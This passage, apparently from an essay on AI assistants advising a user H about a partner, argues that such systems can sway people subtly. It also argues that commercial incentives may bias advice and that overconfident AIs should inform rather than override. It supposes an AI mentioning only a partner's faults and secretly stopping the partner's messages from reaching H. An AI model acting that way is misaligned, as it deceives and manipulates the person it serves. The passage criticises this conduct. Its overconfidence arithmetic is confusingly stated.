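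A developer shouldn't judge an AI's warnings only by how many people change their minds. They should also test the AI with users who are right, which *BASIS* didn't do, and check whether those users keep their view.

Systems can influence people without arguing with them. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both studies predate today's AI assistants and didn't involve conversations. An assistant that knows H's history and can answer every objection has more ways of influencing H than a news feed, and H may find it harder to notice that the assistant has mentioned only the partner's faults.

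H should also be able to find out whether the AI's developer benefits from the advice. Ambuehl and colleagues made sure that participants gained no money by restricting others, so that any restriction would reflect the participants' views about what was good for people. There is no such guarantee with commercial AI. Some people already depend emotionally on AI companions, and a company that sells companionship may earn more if H stays single. Advice against a human partner would then deserve extra suspicion, even if every statement in it were accurate.

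An AI can also mislead H by being overconfident. Suppose it puts q at 0.9, but people are mistaken in only 60% of the cases where it is this confident. It will override them expecting a value of 6 but achieve only 3, when informing them would have achieved 6. A widely used AI could repeat this error with thousands of couples, whereas a meddling friend usually affects only one.

Informing H also gives the AI a chance to discover its own mistake. If it tells H that the partner is about to move abroad, H can reply that the partner turned the job down last week. An AI that had stopped passing on the partner's messages without telling H would not have learned this.
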